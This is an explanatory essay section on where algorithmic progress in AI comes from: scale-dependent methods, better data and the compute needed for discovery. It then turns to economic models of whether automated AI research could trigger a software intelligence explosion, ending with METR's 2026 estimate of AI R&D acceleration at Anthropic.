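If methods really became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to find the innovations responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them. They took a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more computing power the altered network needed to reach the same loss.

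| Innovation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each step instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding, a way to mark each token's position | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer rule for how units respond | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Less than 1.05 times |

These improvements are useful, but none comes close to accounting for a factor of 22,000. Their gains also overlap. When the team reversed four changes that researchers had made since 2017, the separate gains implied that the network would need 3.55 times as much computing power, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. For all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9.

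Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. For the same reason, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will probably give too large a total.

The team then included other people's estimates for three improvements that were hard to test at this size. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might double efficiency. Better datasets might triple it, and better ways of dividing text into tokens might increase it by another factor of 1.6. The total gain was only about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

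### A gain that grows with the machine

The team found much of the missing factor by making the networks bigger. They trained Transformers of many sizes alongside LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design before the Transformer. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, as the part that no model can remove. If *C* is the number of training operations, what remains is:

LSTM: 39.7 ÷ C⁰·⁰⁶⁷

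Transformer: 86.2 ÷ C⁰·⁰⁹³

The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as computing power grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as a Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as many to bring it down to 2.5. Reversing the changes that researchers made to the Transformer after 2017 barely changed its exponent, which was 0.089 without them.

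The ratio of the exponents, 0.093 ÷ 0.067, is about 1.39, so when a Transformer's computing power increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase about 24-fold (10 to the power of 1.39) to match it. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its computing power. A method whose advantage grows with computing power is a *scale-dependent innovation*.

Suppose a researcher has two new methods. Method A doubles efficiency at every scale. Method B improves efficiency by only 20 percent in a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, but its advantage grows with scale at the same rate as the Transformer's.

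| Training operations | Gain from method A | Gain from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 7 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 40 |
| 10²² | 2 | 230 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 1,300 |

A graphics card like the one that sold for $999 in 2025 could do the smallest run in a couple of minutes. Based on that run, the researcher would keep method A and probably discard method B, whose gain at that size is only 1.2. But without method B, a company training a model with 10²⁴ operations would need 1,300 times as much computing power, even if nobody had improved the method since the small test.

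The other scale-dependent innovation Gundlach's team identified was Hoffmann's finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's earlier advice works nearly as well for runs of the size he tested, but it becomes more wasteful as runs get larger.

The team extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Hoffmann's rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

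Their own total, before rounding, is a 3,360-fold gain. Because the gains multiply, counting doublings is the fairest way to divide the credit. The total is 11.7 doublings, and the two scale-dependent innovations account for 10.3 of them, or 88 percent.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest networks in these experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of a 2023 computing budget, so small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated total gain. The team tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to about 36,000. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of it in every case, so their share is more reliable than the total.

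The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might keep up at larger scales. However, an earlier study of speech by Droppo and Elibol also found that Transformers improved faster with scale.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes a test that would not need such a long extrapolation. It would measure how much the ability of models with the same training budget rises each year, and whether it rises faster for large budgets than for small ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues didn't have enough leading models at very different scales to run this test. When they held budgets roughly fixed, they found yearly gains between 0.1 and 1.6 points on their scale, with no obvious trend. (The best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year, helped by growing budgets.)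 Small experiments on text prediction give good support for scale dependence, but nobody has confirmed it for the overall ability of the largest models.

Gundlach's team may also have underestimated how much progress depends on scale, because they treated mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with computing power. The estimated gain is 7 times at 10²² operations in one study and 20 times at only 10²⁰ in the other. These estimates are far apart, but both would increase the share of progress that depends on scale.

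Scale dependence also makes the rate of algorithmic progress hard to define. A company could train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer on a bigger machine every year without inventing anything. By Gundlach's figures, its methods would become about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Some of the rapid algorithmic progress that forecasters expect to continue may likewise come from bigger machines rather than new methods.

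### Better data

The other main explanation is that developers now train their models on better text. Epoch AI's essay cites Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) as the best case for this. Developers used to train on more or less raw web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models, much of it aimed at tasks they want the new model to do well. They also spend heavily on training data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

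Epoch AI's most striking example is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training computation, but that figure excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Distillation makes it easier to reproduce what an existing model can do, so it better explains why smaller companies catch up quickly than how any company gets ahead.

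Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of data and methods separately. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. They couldn't compare losses because the collections differ in difficulty, so they used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes 3.7 times.

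Multiplying those two figures gives 44, but the 2025 recipe with the 2025 text was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe with the 2019 text, because the gains overlap, as they did in Gundlach's experiments. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 1.57 a year, roughly half as fast on a logarithmic scale as the threefold annual rate that people usually take from Ho's 2024 paper.

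Small experiments may exaggerate the importance of clean data. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training data matters a great deal. A large model can learn from much messier text, and filtering too strictly would leave it with too little training data. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as computing power grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think their figure understates the value of work on the models, because much of that work keeps very large training runs from breaking down. A method that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations possible may save no computing power in a run of 10¹⁹.

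So data quality and scale dependence probably both matter, but nobody knows how much each contributes. Ho points out that models kept improving during a recent year in which training budgets hardly grew. Better data can explain this more easily than scale dependence can.

Better data is also hard to classify as a product of either hardware or insight. Companies get it by paying people to write and check examples, using models to filter and generate text, and testing different mixtures of data. Most of this work takes effort rather than insight, as the hardware argument requires, but cheaper chips lower the cost of only some of it.

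### How much computing power a discovery takes

Gundlach's experiments measure how much an innovation helps once it has been found. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied how much computing power people had needed to find such innovations. He listed 36 that were used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the operations in all its experiments where he could, and noted how fast the hardware was.

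Many of the discoveries took little computing power. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Training GPT-3 three years later took about 7,500 times as many. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they compute the same result more efficiently. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a way to divide the training of one model among many chips, required a large cluster.

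Barnett then imagined that a government had limited researchers' computing power. If nobody had been allowed more operations than it took to train GPT-2, researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations. A limit of eight H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, gave about the same result. He concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

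But the computing requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed more than a trivial amount of training, the number of operations used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the increase came from bigger budgets. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations to develop, more than it took to train GPT-3.

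Barnett's totals also understate how much computing power researchers used, because papers usually leave out failed experiments. They often leave out the large runs that later confirmed an idea, as well as the earlier research it was based on. The major closed laboratories publish too little to include. However, researchers with plenty of computing power have little reason to be frugal, so they might have used more than they needed.

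### What hardware does for methods

Computing power and efficiency rose together throughout this period, for which there are three possible explanations. More hardware may let researchers run the experiments that lead to new methods. It may make existing methods worth using. Or it may have little effect on methods, and computing power and efficiency may have risen together only because a promising field attracts both money and talented researchers.

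Experiments can distinguish between these explanations better than historical records can. Gundlach's team compared the same two designs at different scales and found that the newer one's advantage grew with scale, though nobody had improved it. This is strong evidence that better hardware makes existing methods more useful. Patel and Han compared methods from different years at the same scale and found a 15-fold gain in six years. Bigger training runs can't explain that gain, though researchers may have needed a growing supply of computing power to discover the improvements behind it.

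Reinforcement learning is a less exact example of hardware making an old idea useful. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. Millidge argues that the method began to work for language models partly because they had become good enough to earn some reward before being trained with it. Ho thinks that training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time. No one has cleanly measured how the gain from reinforcement learning grows with scale.

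The evidence that more computing power speeds up algorithmic progress by allowing more experiments is mixed. Barnett's totals suggest that many good ideas don't need much computing power. But Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Method B in the example above has the opposite problem. In both cases, researchers need large runs to learn which ideas to keep, even if small runs are enough to come up with the ideas.

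This partly supports the hardware argument. Scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as computing power grows, so finding them takes less insight. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody has yet discovered the Transformer in 2026. It would be very hard to keep missing it, because even someone who built a bad one would see at once that it was better than an LSTM. The bad one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, even if a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient.

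If Gundlach's team is right, most of the measured gains since 2012 came from two ideas that became more valuable as computing power grew, but people still had to develop those ideas. Progress of this kind needs little inspiration in most years but a great deal in a few. That makes it harder to forecast than progress from many small improvements, because measured gains could keep rising steadily for years after the last big idea.

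### If computing power stopped growing

If training runs stopped getting bigger, the Transformer's advantage over older designs would stop growing too. Forethought calculated the effect from an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, in which the total gain was larger. Methods became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as budgets grew, but they would have become only 155 times more efficient if the budget had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the 155-fold gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

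The figures from Patel and Han suggest a similar slowdown. A tenfold gain in efficiency takes about two years at threefold a year, and about five years at 1.57-fold. The slower rate is still faster than Moore's law, so progress would slow considerably but not stop.

These rates could be too high for a world without hardware growth, because researchers made the improvements while they had more computing power for experiments every year. The rates could also be too low, because people have had many years to explore what works at 10¹⁸ operations and much less time to explore what works at 10²⁶. If hardware growth stopped tomorrow, many methods that suit the biggest existing machines might still be undiscovered. Researchers can't tell from small experiments how many there are.

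Scale dependence also affects whether people could prevent or delay advanced AI. Barnett's result makes limits on computing power look weak, since researchers could have found half of the innovations under a strict limit. But his count doesn't measure how much those innovations would have helped under that limit. People could have discovered the Transformer, for example, but not run it at the scale where most of its advantage appears. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore slow progress more than Barnett's count suggests. It would also need less tightening over time than the old estimate of threefold annual progress implied.

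The opposite policy, in which governments let computing power grow but slow the improvement of methods, looks much harder. Forethought discusses one such proposal, AI 2040, in which training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035. Each increase in scale would make undiscovered methods more valuable and easier to recognise, so governments would have to suppress ideas that were becoming more obvious every year.

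## 2024 and 2025: models of AI research with and without more hardware

If hardware stopped improving, human researchers would find better methods more slowly. AI systems doing the same research might not slow down, because each gain in efficiency would let the same machines run more copies of them. From 2024 onwards, economists and forecasters used simple models to study whether this loop could keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips.

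### How each doubling compares with the last

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the problem with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same hardware can then run two researchers, and the number doubles again with each further doubling of efficiency. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months.

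The general rule needs two quantities. *S* is all the research that anyone has done on AI software so far, and *A* is the efficiency of that software:

A = Sʳ

The exponent *r*, the returns to software research, is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. It is the ratio of λ to β in Ord's equation. To double *A*, people or machines must increase *S* by a factor of 2^(1/r), meaning 2 raised to the power 1/r. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing it, so:

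time for this doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 11 hours |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 months |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, *r* is infinite because every doubling takes the same amount of work.

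Progress with an *r* below 1 can still be fast for a while. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the first five doublings take 300 days and make software about 30 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson think this may be roughly as fast as the best AI systems now improve from hardware, spending and software combined. An *r* above 1 can't last forever, because at the physical limits of efficiency more research would achieve nothing and *r* would be zero. Eth and Davidson expect software to still be far from those limits when AI can first do all of AI research. Developers will probably train that AI with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that its software could be made much more efficient.

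The formula leaves out duplicated work. Including it would not change the threshold, but progress would speed up or slow down more gradually than in the table.

### Where the estimates of r come from

The easiest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024) warn that this works only when both have grown steadily. For each of four kinds of software, they combined an average rate of improvement with counts of people who had published on it. If their model is right, each interval in the table has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

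| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a planning method | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but the data behind them are limited. The two-year figure for satisfiability combines the usual rate of Moore's law with a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a program needs, not how much computing power. Counting authors is also a rough way to measure research, since a field may depend on ideas from outside it.

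Erdil and colleagues had much better data for chess, because the chess program Stockfish has a public record of its strength and of the tests its developers run before accepting a change. Using 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, they estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simpler method of dividing one growth rate by the other would have given 2.4, which is too high by a factor of about three. The field with the best data therefore has the lowest of these estimates. But the research input here is the number of tests completed each day, and tests run on computers, so the result may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to thinking.

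The same method gave an *r* of about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole American economy. But research and productivity had risen together so closely that, for separating λ from β, 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that research, as measured, had no effect on productivity.

Eth and Davidson started with the estimate of *r* for computer vision, which they considered the most relevant case, and adjusted it. They thought that adding the gains from fine-tuning and from running models faster to those from better training methods might double *r*. Including AI's new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly leave out, might double it again. Their best guess was an *r* of about 1 to 4. They cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers had made this progress while computing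 power was growing quickly.

These adjustments are judgments, and each one is larger than the gap between 1.44 and the threshold. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated *r* for language models at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their estimate beside the others. We can't tell from any of these figures what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and their computers stayed the same.

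### A ceiling on research speed

AI researchers need to run experiments, and experiments use computing power. The production function that forecasters now argue about, of the kind Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998, is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the speed of research, *L* is labour and *K* is the computing power for experiments. α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. The exponent ρ sets how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and if ρ is negative, research needs both.

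Set *L*, *K* and *Y* to 1 for today, with equal weights. Now let *L* grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and what remains is:

maximum speed = 0.5^(1/ρ)

The ceiling is 0.5 to the power −5, or 32, when ρ is −0.2, and 2 when ρ is −1. The table shows how quickly research approaches the ceiling.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
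| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A ceiling eventually stops any explosion, even if *r* is above 1. Once research reaches its top speed, adding AI researchers no longer helps, but each doubling still takes more work than the last. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.89 times as long without a ceiling. Values of ρ that are close together can allow very different amounts of progress before the explosion stops. A thousandfold increase in labour speeds research up tenfold if ρ is −0.2, but only twofold if ρ is −1.

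### Epoch's case and Davidson's reply

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that the ceiling could be low. They knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at the rest of the economy, where labour and equipment usually can't easily replace each other. Oberfield and Raval's study of American manufacturing implied a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, unlimited labour would speed up research less than sixfold. The Epoch researchers concluded that software improvement would slow to a halt before efficiency rose tenfold.

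Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, quotes this argument and calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to an explosion. He doubts that factories are a good guide to how strong the objection is. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varies by about a factor of two, while the loop might increase AI labour by many factors of ten. Most estimates also cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't put the extra ones to use at first. Its owners can reorganise the work over several years, and fast AI researchers might do the same in days.

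Factory studies also count workers but don't measure the effect of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times. Better researchers could design more informative experiments, stop useless ones early and catch mistakes before wasting a large run. They could also work on things that need few large experiments, such as the tools and instructions around a finished model. For these reasons, Davidson thinks that a maximum speed below 10 is implausible and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

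His best argument is that researchers need experiments, and better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When a training method becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. In the CES function, *K* then grows along with *L*. If both inputs double, research speed doubles whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling on research speed disappears.

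A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative enough. Better methods don't make more of these experiments possible, because the largest runs use all the computing power companies can afford. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest runs grew much faster than the total supply of computing power. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed. This reply is weaker if Gundlach's team is right, since bigger machines could have kept measured progress fast even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

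Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments to the way both sides used the formula. He gave the example of a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. Someone there could set Bob's labour to 1, assume a ρ of −0.4 and conclude that a billion geniuses would speed up research only a few times. That conclusion would be absurd, because real companies already progress far faster than Bob could. The ceiling depends on how much each input limits research today, and anyone who gives the inputs equal weights is assuming the answer to that question. With a ρ of −0.2, the maximum speed is 32 times today's if labour has half the weight, but about 8 times if it has one-third and 243 times if it has two-thirds.

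Davidson and Epoch's researchers disagree more about the formula than about the outcome. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software could deliver a gain of at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho expects strong bottlenecks and leans against an explosion, but still gives a gain of that size about a 15 percent chance.

### What AI companies' spending implies

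In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 observations of wages, staff numbers, the price of computing and the size of training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing becomes cheaper, a company should buy much more of it if computers can easily replace people, but should hardly change the mix if it needs both in fixed proportions.

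The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company increases its computing power per employee by σ percent. The formula is σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so a σ below 1 means research speed has a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways and got one value below 1 and one above it.

| Input that companies combine with labour | Its price compared with wages | Share of spending on it | Estimated σ |
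|---|---|---|---|
| Computer operations | Fell | Rose | 2.58 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | Rose | Rose | −0.10 |

Computing operations became much cheaper over the decade, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If researchers mainly need operations, companies were replacing labour with something cheaper. But the largest models grew so fast that experiments close to their size became more expensive. If researchers need those experiments, companies kept paying more because they could not do without them. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

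Whitfill and Wu point out that if operations were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result. It changed the result completely, which counts against the higher figure. The lower figure also has a serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research. They assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. It also puts the size of training runs on both sides of the equation, which leaves little for prices to explain and makes an estimate near zero unsurprising.

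The study therefore can't establish whether the ceiling exists, but it shows that the answer depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. If they do, AI researchers can run more useful experiments by improving software. Otherwise, the number they can run depends on hardware.

### Correcting r for computing power

Ho and Whitfill made the same point with *r*. Estimates that count only researchers credit them with discoveries that also needed more computing power. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on computing doubled about 1.9 times a year and staff about 1.2 times. If computing accounts for two-thirds of the research input, the combined input doubled about 1.66 times a year. Training methods doubled in efficiency about 1.6 times a year, so *r* is 0.96 (1.6 divided by 1.66) before any further correction.

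On fixed hardware, only the labour part of the input can grow. Doubling it raises research speed by a factor of 2 to the power one-third, or 26 percent, in the case where ρ is 0. The number to compare with 1 is then *r* times one-third:

0.96 × 1/3 = 0.32

The same correction lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the estimate for computer vision from 1.44 to 0.48. With the figures for OpenAI, each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. This calculation assumes no ceiling; a negative ρ would impose one and slow the doublings further.

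The correction assumes that better software doesn't increase the supply of useful experiments. If it increases that supply as fast as it increases AI labour, the division by three is unnecessary and the figure returns to 0.96, almost at the threshold. Whether the figure is far below the threshold or close to it therefore depends mostly on how well small experiments predict large ones, which hasn't been measured.

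Two other corrections would move *r* in opposite directions. Replacing the older estimate of threefold yearly progress with Ho's tenfold estimate would roughly double *r*. Forethought's calculation for training runs of constant size would cut *r* nearly in half, because gains that depend on scale would stop growing.

Training time is another obstacle, because the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Each round of the loop would then be shorter than the last. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can't go to infinity unless the rounds keep getting shorter.

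### If hardware keeps improving

Nobody expects chipmakers to stop work on the day AI can do research. With growing hardware, an *r* below 1 no longer makes progress fade. Suppose that computing power doubles *h* times a year, software efficiency doubles *s* times a year, and AI supplies all the research labour. AI labour then doubles *h* + *s* times a year. If labour is all that research needs, software settles into a pace where:

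s = r × (h + s), so s = h × r ÷ (1 − r)

With an *r* of 0.5, software doubles as often as hardware. At 0.8 it doubles four times as often, and at 0.9 nine times as often. The loop multiplies the hardware trend but doesn't run away, and if hardware stops improving, the steady growth of software eventually stops too.

The multiplier is smaller when research also needs computing power for experiments. With an *r* of 0.96 and two-thirds of the weight on computing, software would double about 1.4 times for every doubling of hardware. At OpenAI, it recently doubled about 0.85 times for each doubling of spending on computing. Replacing all the human researchers would therefore make software progress about two-thirds faster in the long run, a big change but far from an explosion, though the jump at the start could be much larger.

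The self-improvement loop may also increase the supply of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues include the possibility that better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data. This could relieve the bottlenecks that are permanent in a model with fixed hardware, though people would still have to build power stations and chip factories.

### Estimates from 2026

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, published a new estimate in October 2026. He objected that the usual model assumes enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount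 of computing power.

In his model, an explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Each has its own version of *r*, and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates.

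Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. For capability he gets 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. That estimate relies on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of the longest tasks that models can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46 percent of the growth to software and calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. He has to assume that length determines how hard a task is for AI, but a short decision about which project to pursue may be harder than a week of routine programming.

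He then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion. He warns against reading that figure as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency grows. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest growth did. His sources give very different estimates of that rate. One, based on the falling price of running models, would by itself give an *r* of about 1.4. Another, which counts only the gains in Gundlach's experiments that don't depend on scale, would give about 0.1.

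His model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49 percent figure doesn't account for the bottleneck that Epoch's researchers worry about most. But it also leaves out AI with better judgment than any human researcher, which could speed up progress.

Cunningham and colleagues used a different test. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From speed-ups reported among engineers, they estimated that the actual gain per point had been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and was rising. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain acceleration at the time, but in their model it could become strong enough later, and weaken again if a bottleneck appeared. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an overview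 from the same month, calls the existing evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed" but takes the possibility of radical acceleration seriously.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from statistics on past progress and should now run experiments. A company could randomly assign different computing budgets to similar researchers and compare how much they improve a model. If those with a tenth of the budget found nearly as many improvements, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. Another experiment would test how many innovations that work in small models also work in large ones. A third would separate the gains due to better data from those due to better algorithms, as Patel and Han did for small models.

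Testing the most important cases would require very large training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Randomly assigning computing budgets would also show what human researchers do with less computing power, while AI researchers with far more time to think might find other ways to save it. But even a rough result would improve on estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

Companies could help without running new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The first two figures would replace the assumptions that most affect the estimates of both σ and *r*.

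### Consequences for premises 3 and 4

If *r* is above 1 and small experiments are good enough, premise 4 is true in its strongest form. Hardware determines when AI can first do the research and how many copies can start work, but after that, AI could improve rapidly without any new chips. Limits on new hardware would come too late to prevent the acceleration. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking or limiting computing power.

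If the corrected *r* is below 1, AI still helps to build better AI, but continued progress depends on a steady supply of cheap hardware. That result would fit Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace, but not Good's expectation of an explosion. Limits on hardware would also be much more effective, since they would slow software progress as well.

A strong bottleneck would be a bigger problem for premise 3, which claims that cheap computing power can replace most of the insight. As Greenblatt noticed, the CES function treats thinking and experiments symmetrically, so with such a bottleneck even unlimited experiments can't make up for missing thought. He imagined today's researchers working with a man and an abacus, and concluding from the same formula that modern chips would make them only a few times faster. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, infinitely powerful computers would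 speed up today's human researchers at most 32 times. Cheap hardware could speed up research further only by running AI that also does the thinking, which would make premise 3 depend on premise 4.

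## 2026: measurements of AI speeding up its own development

Until 2026, people modelling the self-improvement loop had to guess most of what happened inside the few companies that might be running it. That November, two of them released figures. Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine its internal records and publish its conclusions, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Both sets of figures show progress speeding up, but they are less clear about how much of the speedup came from AI and how much of it would continue without more hardware.

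### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training runs, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models. They judged unreleased models by their scores and did not ask to try them.

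The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. From October 2025 the score rose about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

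The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

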